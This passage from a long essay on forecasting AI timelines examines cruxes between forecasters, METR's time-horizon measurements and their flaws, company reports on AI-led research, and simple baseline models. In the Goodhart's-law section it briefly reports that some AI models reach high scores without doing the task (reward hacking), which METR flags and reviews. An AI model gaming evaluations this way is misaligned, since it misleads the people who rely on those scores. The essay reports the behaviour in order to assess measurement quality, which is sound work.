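In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, makes the disagreement about how fast AI will spread precise enough for others to state their own figures. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that *could* do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this will take under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it will take under ten. Nobody can score these forecasts before AI reaches the first threshold,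 because the gap is measured from that point. A forecaster who wants an earlier answer could measure the same gap for one occupation, such as translation, and then argue about how far the result applies to others, such as law.

### What AI researchers said would change their minds

Another way to find cruxes is to ask the people doing the research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked what milestones might indicate a rapid acceleration and, often, what evidence would change the participant's mind.

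Of the 25 interviews, 22 contained an answer. Coding ability, including the length of tasks that AI can do alone, came up in eight. One professor would be impressed by 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI. In five interviews, participants wanted an existence proof, a single demonstration that AI can do something, even if not yet reliably. One suggested an AI system that trains a seven-billion-parameter language model with very little human help. Three interviews included a direct measure of how much AI speeds up researchers, such as a tenfold gain.

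Some answers were close to forecasting questions. A researcher at a leading company assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months and that five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, a working week. Those doublings would take 20 months, until about spring 2027. A doctoral student would count as a milestone an AI proposing a new method for the later stages of training and showing that it worked on a model of about 30 billion parameters. The student also expected that within one or two years AI would find ways to make the initial training significantly more efficient.

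Most of the other answers had no deadline, and all the examples that Field and colleagues quote would point towards faster progress, which makes them less useful as tests. The participants also gave no probabilities, so it is unclear whether a given milestone would change their forecasts by five percentage points or by fifty.

Many of them did agree on what makes the question hard. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. The ability to come up with good ideas may therefore be a better crux than coding, since even many sceptics expected AI to become good at coding. One participant proposed testing whether models can judge research ideas in a field whose papers they have not seen. Another doubted that even experts can recognise a major idea before it succeeds, which would make the test slow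 and hard to score.

The sample limits what the counts can show. The interviewers invited 182 people, of whom 86 per cent refused or did not reply, and they found ten of the 25 participants through personal networks or other participants' recommendations. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles, so coding might not have come first with a different mix of participants.

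The answers may also be hard to observe. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Without one, outsiders would depend on reports like METR's.

### Where known opponents disagree before 2029

Daniel Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to bring gradual change, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

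That November, they published their points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both teams thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, while the three *AI 2027* authors who signed had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

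Some of this agreement comes from vague wording. Two people can both call an outcome "possible", or say they would not be "that surprised" by it, when one gives it a 15 per cent chance and the other 60 per cent. Attaching probabilities to the statement might have revealed the disagreement that the workshop was looking for.

The two teams also interpret the same results differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks measure real work badly, so a perfect score on a coding test would tell them little about whether AI can replace programmers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but assumes a smaller one, and it treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence. High scores on those tests would therefore be a crux for the *AI 2027* team but would hardly matter to Narayanan and Kapoor. Both teams would take the arrival of self-improving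 AI seriously as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such AI to lead to superintelligence, but they have conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improving AI is achieved.

A year later, Kokotajlo no longer held one of the shared predictions. In a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, he said there was a more than 50 per cent chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. If Narayanan and Kapoor still think as they did in 2025, the two sides now have the near-term disagreement they could not find at the workshop, and they will know the answer in little more than two years.

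Kokotajlo's opponent in that conversation was Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil puts the same chance at around 20 per cent, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Both thought the difference was fairly small and that people need a serious plan in either case. They had once disagreed much more. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue with Ajeya Cotra, their median forecasts for AI able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs were four years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. In a later discussion, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil described the three positions as a factor of three apart.

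Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, more than 20 years earlier than his 2023 answer. Kokotajlo's old answer pointed to late 2027, and he now thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in that year. The milestones are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but most of the change was in Erdil's forecast. The ratio between their forecast waiting times has not shrunk, however. In 2023 the forecasts were four and 40 years away, and now they are about one and 13 years away.

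Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep making AI research more productive with a fixed stock of computing power and real-world data, so that, say, ten years of progress happen in six months. He gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years because he finds the evidence for it insufficient. Kokotajlo thinks that progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI research is automated, and that present weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, will then disappear fairly quickly.

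Their predictions for 2027 give limited help in deciding between their views. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who expects superintelligence that year would presumably expect these too, so success at either would not favor one forecaster over the other. Failure at both would count more heavily against Kokotajlo. The most direct test is whether AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, but if it isn't, Kokotajlo could still be right about the timing, because he also considers 2028 and 2029 plausible.

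Even the outcome at the start of 2029 would not show decisively whose probabilities were better. An observer who initially trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally, and reads Kokotajlo's "over 50" as 55 per cent, should give Erdil's view 64 per cent if AI more competent than any expert has not arrived by then. If it has, the observer should give Kokotajlo's view 73 per cent. A question about the mechanism might distinguish the two views better, such as whether a company's algorithms improve faster each year after allowing for the growth in its computing power. Erdil's view implies that this acceleration will fade early, while Kokotajlo's implies that it will probably continue.

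### When cruxes fail

People often choose a crux, such as a benchmark score, because it is easy to check. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel forecast that the best AI would solve 33 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The experts had clearly underestimated progress on this test. But the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three. Anyone who had planned to move their AGI forecast by ten years on this result would have based the change on very few problems.

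More convenient questions tend to be less relevant. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a warning threshold becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. The same applies to cruxes. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving AI a few long, messy real-world tasks and studying closely how it does, which is less convenient but more relevant. In the first experiment of their project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), they had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. Such a result is closer to ordinary work than a benchmark score is, but one app cannot give a success rate, and the two camps could easily disagree about how much the human help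 mattered.

Some disagreements have no early crux, because both views predict the same events until the milestone arrives. People who think superintelligence would follow human-level AI within months and people who think it would take decades may forecast the same progress until then. More questions about that progress won't help them, but they can look for smaller versions of the later process, such as the effect of partly automated research on the pace of progress. If they find none, reporting the disagreement as unresolved is more honest than picking a benchmark and pretending it is relevant.

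People also fail to update as they said they would. Suppose the answer to Ann and Ben's question is yes, and Ben, who had promised to go to 30 per cent, goes only to 15. He may have a good reason. His 30 per cent was an average over all the ways a yes could come about, and this one may have been unimpressive, as when a model barely passes a threshold on 15 problems. Other news from the same two years may have lowered his forecast. Or he may not want to concede to Ann. We can tell these explanations apart only if he names the other news and says how much it moved him, or points to something he wrote beforehand about which kinds of yes would count for less.

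Forecasters do sometimes change their minds substantially. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, and that he now expects it by 2030. He credits three months of debates, AI's progress in fields where computers can check the answers, and evidence such as METR's work at Anthropic. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts have moved in both directions. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to 2030, and his two co-signatories' medians went from 2031 to 2033 and 2035. The whole team then moved to earlier dates in 2026.

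A forecaster's account of a change of mind is easier to check if they wrote down a conditional forecast beforehand, though one failure to update as predicted proves little. If Ben changes his forecasts by only a quarter as much as he said he would on ten questions in a row, Ann has good reason to discount his next conditional forecast, and Ben has good reason to revise it.

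## Checking the measurements behind a trend

Forecasters can agree on a question and still draw the wrong conclusion if the data behind the answer are badly measured. The risk is greatest when they extrapolate from past AI scores, which is how many of the near dates are produced. An extrapolation supports a date only if the test measures the ability being forecast (construct validity) and scores from different versions of the test are comparable. Forecasters who predict ability from another variable, such as computing power, also need both measurements for the same AI systems. The scores should come from independent sources, or one group's mistake may affect all of them.

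### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For 21 tasks, its researchers estimated the length. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a computer scored the results.

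For each AI system, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is one half, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which in the 2025 data was four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. A system with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks, 36 per cent of four-hour tasks and 12 per cent of 20-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 35 seconds or less. METR has too few tasks to check a success rate that high, but the calculation shows that a system with a two-hour horizon is far from doing two hours of work reliably.

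The seven-month doubling time comes from plotting each model's horizon against its release date. The estimate was 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon together.

The later values in the table come from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the newest from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

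| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Version 1.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Version 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Version 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Version 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Expanded, November 2026 |

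According to the same report, the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds "and are getting harder to measure".

### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against most of the common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon is not how long the AI itself works, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any job for a day. The tasks come mainly from software and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed were new to the material.

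How long a task takes depends heavily on how well the person knows the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintain it. AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A task that counts as eight hours on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the code between half an hour and an hour and a half.

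Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This supports using the horizon to judge how fast AI is improving more than to judge what it can do today, and a forecaster needs to know both to estimate a date.

The rate is also less certain than a single doubling time suggests, because it varies between tests. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software bugs, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the horizon for models from 2024 doubled every 143 days, about half as fast. The results on both tests support exponential growth.

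In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects to the unrealistic tasks and to the small, biased sample of human testers. METR's figures partly support the second objection. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR timed only the successes, so the task lengths reflect only people who could do the task. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong. The test measures something relevant to software work, since scores on it have risen from seconds to hours and messier tasks show a similar trend. Across all valuable tasks, however, METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude.

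METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's scale counts both as a tenfold gain. Most of the rise in measured time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls within this flat stretch, so it probably overstates how much AI improved in those 21 months. The flat stretch doesn't explain the later growth from 40 minutes to many hours.

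### Costa's audit of the public record

Forecasters would like to relate AI systems' abilities to computing power, because they can estimate how much computing power companies will buy. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to build such a forecast and concluded that the public data could not support it without strong extra assumptions. He then audited the data on 62 AI systems, with a cut-off of 12 August 2026.

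Of these systems, 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model, and 27 are closed. Estimates of training compute exist for all the open systems but only eight of the closed ones. METR horizons exist for 26 closed systems and none of the open ones. Only seven systems have both, and none is from 2026, because every closed model from that year in his sample lacks a compute figure. Even a smooth line through seven points can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms or data that arrived at the same time.

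Costa also counted the sources of the 71 quantitative results in his record, such as benchmark scores and field experiments. Of these, 52, or 73 per cent, come from METR's time-horizon programme. To measure the concentration, he squared each source's share and added up the squares, which gave 0.542. One divided by 0.542 is 1.85, so the record's 16 sources are as concentrated as fewer than two sources of equal size. If METR's human timings are wrong, the error affects all 52 results.

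That percentage depends heavily on Costa's choices. He is the sole author and selected the 62 systems himself, and he says they are not a census. He chose many of them for the analysis of compute and horizons he originally planned, which was bound to include a lot of METR's data. The 52 results appear to be two horizons, at 50 and 80 per cent, for each of 26 systems. If each system counted once, METR's share would be 26 out of 45, or 58 per cent. That is still a lot for one nonprofit, and the shortage of compute figures for closed models comes from the companies, not from Costa's selection.

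### When the instrument changes

In January 2026 METR replaced the first version of its task set with version 1.1, which has more long tasks and leaves out some flawed ones. Costa compared the seven systems in his record that METR had measured on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old ones was 1.206, so two systems whose horizons differ by a factor of 2 on the old version differ by a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on the new one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same amount and left the growth rate unchanged.

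Suppose AI improves at a pace that the old version measures as a doubling every seven months. The new version measures 2.3-fold growth over the same seven months, which is a doubling every 7 ÷ 1.206 = 5.8 months. The measured doubling time is more than a month shorter only because the instrument changed.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Costa's 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which gives a new doubling time of 6.9 to 5.0 months. He estimates that to reliably detect a slope 10 per cent away from 1, METR would need about 31 systems measured on both versions, rather than the seven it had. For two versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the slope ranged from about 0.98 to 1.98 depending on how he scaled the scores.

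Version 1.1 may well be more accurate than the old version, which had few long tasks. But it is a mistake to combine early models' scores from the old version with recent models' scores from the new one and then interpret the bend in the trend line as faster progress. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the release, reported that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, and noted that METR's update had made its estimates of progress much faster. The change of version cannot explain all of that speedup, because even the steepest slope in Costa's interval would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to five months. The rest could be real acceleration or noise, and a forecaster can check for acceleration by comparing only models that METR measured with the same tasks.

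### Saturation, contamination and Goodhart's law

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR ran into this problem in early 2026. When it announced version 1.1, METR (2026) warned that relatively few tasks remained that the latest models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest of them. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

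The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and many people took it as a sign of acceleration. But GPT-5.2's figure of about six hours lies inside the newer model's interval. Errors in the tasks affect both models alike, so the comparison is probably more reliable than the width of the interval implies. Still, nobody could say how large the improvement was. From May, METR labelled every measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In November it added much longer tasks, which raised the ceiling but changed the instrument again.

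Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Sarma and colleagues write that researchers have documented it across widely used tests. It may raise a model's score without any gain in ability. To guard against this, METR keeps many of its tasks private and requires outside companies that run open models for it to retain none of the data. Another safeguard is to use unpublished work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished AI papers. The people who wrote those papers supplied their main research questions, and AI agents received thousands of dollars' worth of model use to answer them. The agents cannot have memorised the answers, because the papers were unpublished. As the title states, the agents could not yet do such research, though two papers are too few to estimate how often they would fail.

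According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. An AI system being tested can also aim for the measure. Some models get high scores without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software to flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review them and correct the scores. A model's measured horizon therefore depends partly on how many cases of reward hacking the reviewers catch.

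Developers also aim to improve the skills they can score. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, works best on tasks that a computer can check, and most benchmarks use such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own everyday work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees.

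These results fit Goodhart's law, but they also fit the simpler explanation that judgement is harder than coding and will improve later. Repeated tests would help to distinguish the two. If scores on checkable tasks keep doubling while scores on judgement barely move, forecasters should stop using checkable tasks to predict progress in judgement.

### Programmers at work

The best-known conflict between benchmark scores and field evidence is the METR trial in which programmers felt faster with AI but took 19 per cent longer. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. In early 2025, when the trial took place, the best models already had time horizons of about an hour or more.

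Both results can be right. METR's benchmark measures what AI can do alone on self-contained tasks that a program grades. The trial measured the combined speed of a person and an AI, including the time spent writing instructions and correcting mistakes. The developers in the trial had knowledge of their code that the AI lacked, and they had to meet their projects' standards for style, testing and documentation. The trial's result may not hold for beginners or unfamiliar code.

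METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and mentions the new data in its February progress report (METR, 2026). The follow-up suggested that developers were now probably faster with AI, but it had a selection problem, because many developers kept out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. Suppose that AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the tasks are equally long, AI saves 25 per cent overall. But if the developer withholds four-fifths of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show a saving of only 8 per cent. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it.

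The lesson about self-reports has held up better than the 19 per cent figure. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic that relied partly on a staff survey, and judged that the survey provided little evidence. It cited, among other reasons, the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Anthropic's employees later estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence too, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

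Counting output avoids the problem of perception but can overstate productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which reduces the danger from Goodhart's law. Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate what an eightfold increase in code output means for research. In every model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The result assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

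### Success rates on real research tasks

Companies have begun to publish how well AI handles requests from their own researchers, which is closer to field evidence than a benchmark is. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied widely by type of work. They were 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

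In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark trends are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

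Part of this gap comes from the difference between contractors and people who know the work. If that accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, a factor of roughly two to eight remains. The gap looks smaller at a 50 per cent success rate. OpenAI's agents come close to that rate on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's newest horizon is about a working week, or 10 to 20 times as long. Familiarity with the work could explain nearly all of that gap. So the company data seem to conflict with METR's more on what AI can do reliably than on what it can sometimes do.

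The company figures also have weaknesses. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate will understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

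### Anthropic's 26 per cent and Google's steady trend

AI companies hold the most important evidence about AI's effect on AI research, and their reports seem at first to conflict. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

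| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work led by Claude, as rated by Anthropic's own models | 26% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Growth of its capability index since October 2025, in METR's analysis | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| OpenAI | Growth of its version of Epoch AI's capability index since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year |
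| Google DeepMind | Growth of its internal capability index | Steady |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |

Anthropic's 26 per cent measures how much of the work AI does, while Google's main finding concerns how fast the results improve, so both could be true of the same company. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be smaller if AI led the easiest work, or if the company was short of computing power for experiments.

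Anthropic's 26 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 12 per cent of Google's code changes that needed no human help either, because Anthropic's figure covers all research and development and Google's covers only code. A project that Claude led under a person's supervision might fall within Google's other 88 per cent, because the person steered it. Anthropic's figure also depends on Claude models' ratings of work by Claude, and a small change in what counts as "leading" could change it considerably.

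The capability indexes allow a better comparison, since all three companies track the pace of results. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"), compares OpenAI's 16.4 points a year with the 14 that Epoch AI has measured across the field since late 2024. OpenAI's pace is thus 17 per cent faster, compared with a 90 per cent speed-up at Anthropic and no clear change at Google. But the companies use different tests and starting dates, and Anthropic may have had more room to speed up if its earlier pace was low.

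METR acknowledged this last possibility. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026) reports METR's confidence interval for the 1.9 speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, and lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25 per cent higher than in METR's comparison period, the speed-up would be 1.5, not 1.9.

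The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, with wide uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

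### What evaluators with inside access can add

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and obtained evidence that public data could not provide. Its figure for the company's speed-up was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. METR's researchers also learned from interviews with staff that Claude mostly assisted people and seldom worked on its own, which helps to explain how the company could speed up by more than the 1.35 that the 26 per cent alone would allow.

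An evaluator can also tell readers how much of a conclusion depends on evidence they can't see. METR had secured the right to do so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table doesn't replace the evidence, but it lets readers lower their confidence by a sensible amount. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR relies on AI companies for access and for free use of their models.

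So far METR has analysed only one company's speed-up in this much depth. If evaluators had the same access at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they could apply one index, one starting date and one definition of AI-led work to all three. They could also check the 26 per cent figure by drawing 200 pieces of work at random and having people rate them without seeing the models' ratings. The sampling error would be about six percentage points either way, which is small enough to show whether Claude's ratings are badly off. The companies could publish the result without revealing what the projects were.

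To measure how much faster AI makes the research, evaluators would need something closer to the developer trial, randomly choosing which projects go without AI for a few months. Few companies would agree to that. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. People tend to overrate such tools, as the trial showed, but this answer suggests that recruiting a control group would be hard.

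## Checking a forecasting model

A forecasting model combines measurements with assumptions to produce a date. Even when the measurements are sound, the assumptions about how AI will progress may be wrong. To check the model, forecasters can compare it with a simple baseline, vary its inputs and its structure, test it on outcomes nobody used to build it, and ask outsiders to rebuild it.

### A baseline from past failures

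The simplest baseline uses only the number of years in which researchers have failed to reach the milestone. It relies on a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that success has the same unknown chance every year, and that at the outset every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Averaged over all these values, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that *n* years of failure will be followed by *m* more. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the rule:

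chance of success within *m* more years = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Work on AI began in 1956, so by 2026 there had been 70 yearly failures. The chance of success within ten more years is therefore 10/81, or about 12 per cent. Counting in months would give 12.5 per cent and counting in decades 11, so the unit of time hardly matters compared with other choices.

| What the forecaster counts | Calculation | Chance within ten years |
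|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 10/81 | 12% |
| Years since 2012, when deep learning took off | 10/25 | 40% |
| Years since 1956, with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 | 10/179 | 6% |
| Research effort since 1956, if it doubles every decade | 128/256 | 50% |

The third row corrects an oddity in Laplace's rule, which gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. In 1956 the rule would have given AI a 91 per cent chance of success within a decade. In the fourth row, the seven decades so far contain 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 units of effort, and the next decade will add 128.

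Each row uses a different reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to give a starting probability. None is plainly wrong. Someone who thinks AI before 2012 was a different enterprise has a reason to start counting in 2012, but a forecaster could also choose a starting year to get the answer they want. Reporting the whole range, from 6 to 50 per cent, is safer.

Even a rough baseline shows how strong the evidence in a more elaborate model must be. If the baseline probability is 12 per cent, raising it to 80 per cent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 29.

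Reference classes also matter when forecasters extend a trend. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a simple extrapolation of the leading AI companies' revenue, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually levelled off, as the team concedes. The team still gives the extrapolation some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work. A forecaster who thinks AI belongs with the earlier industries should give the extrapolation very little weight.

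### When extrapolation works

The best-known success is the chess forecast in the 1995 first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which passed the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year.

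Several things made this forecast easier than most. Russell and Norvig extended thirty years of data by only two. Their target was a number on the same scale as the data, so they did not have to guess what rating would be enough. Engineers also kept building faster computers, as they had throughout the period. But the exact year was partly luck, since Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch by a single point.

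METR's time horizons meet fewer of these conditions. The data begin in 2019, and nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. That would justify extending METR's trend into the early 2030s. The project's own simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, although it accepts that they become less reliable the further ahead they go.

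### Biological anchors and their inputs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model first estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain. She used several "anchors", ranging from what one brain computes while a person grows up to what all nervous systems computed during evolution, and these differed by more than ten orders of magnitude. She then projected how much effective compute developers could afford as chips got cheaper, spending rose and algorithms improved. She treated the chance of transformative AI by a given year as the chance that affordable compute would exceed the requirement by then, which reached 50 per cent around 2050.

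Made-up round numbers can show how sensitive such a model is to its inputs. Suppose that transformative AI needs 10^34 operations, that the largest training run in 2020 used 10^24, and that effective compute grows tenfold every three years. Effective compute must then grow tenfold ten times, which takes 30 years and gives a date of 2050. If the requirement is a thousand times smaller, the date is 2041. If the requirement stays at 10^34 but effective compute grows tenfold every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, the date is 2030.

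Faster growth did bring the dates forward. Tom Davidson's later model kept the brain-based requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up research. Its original forecast was 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer figures the forecast is the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

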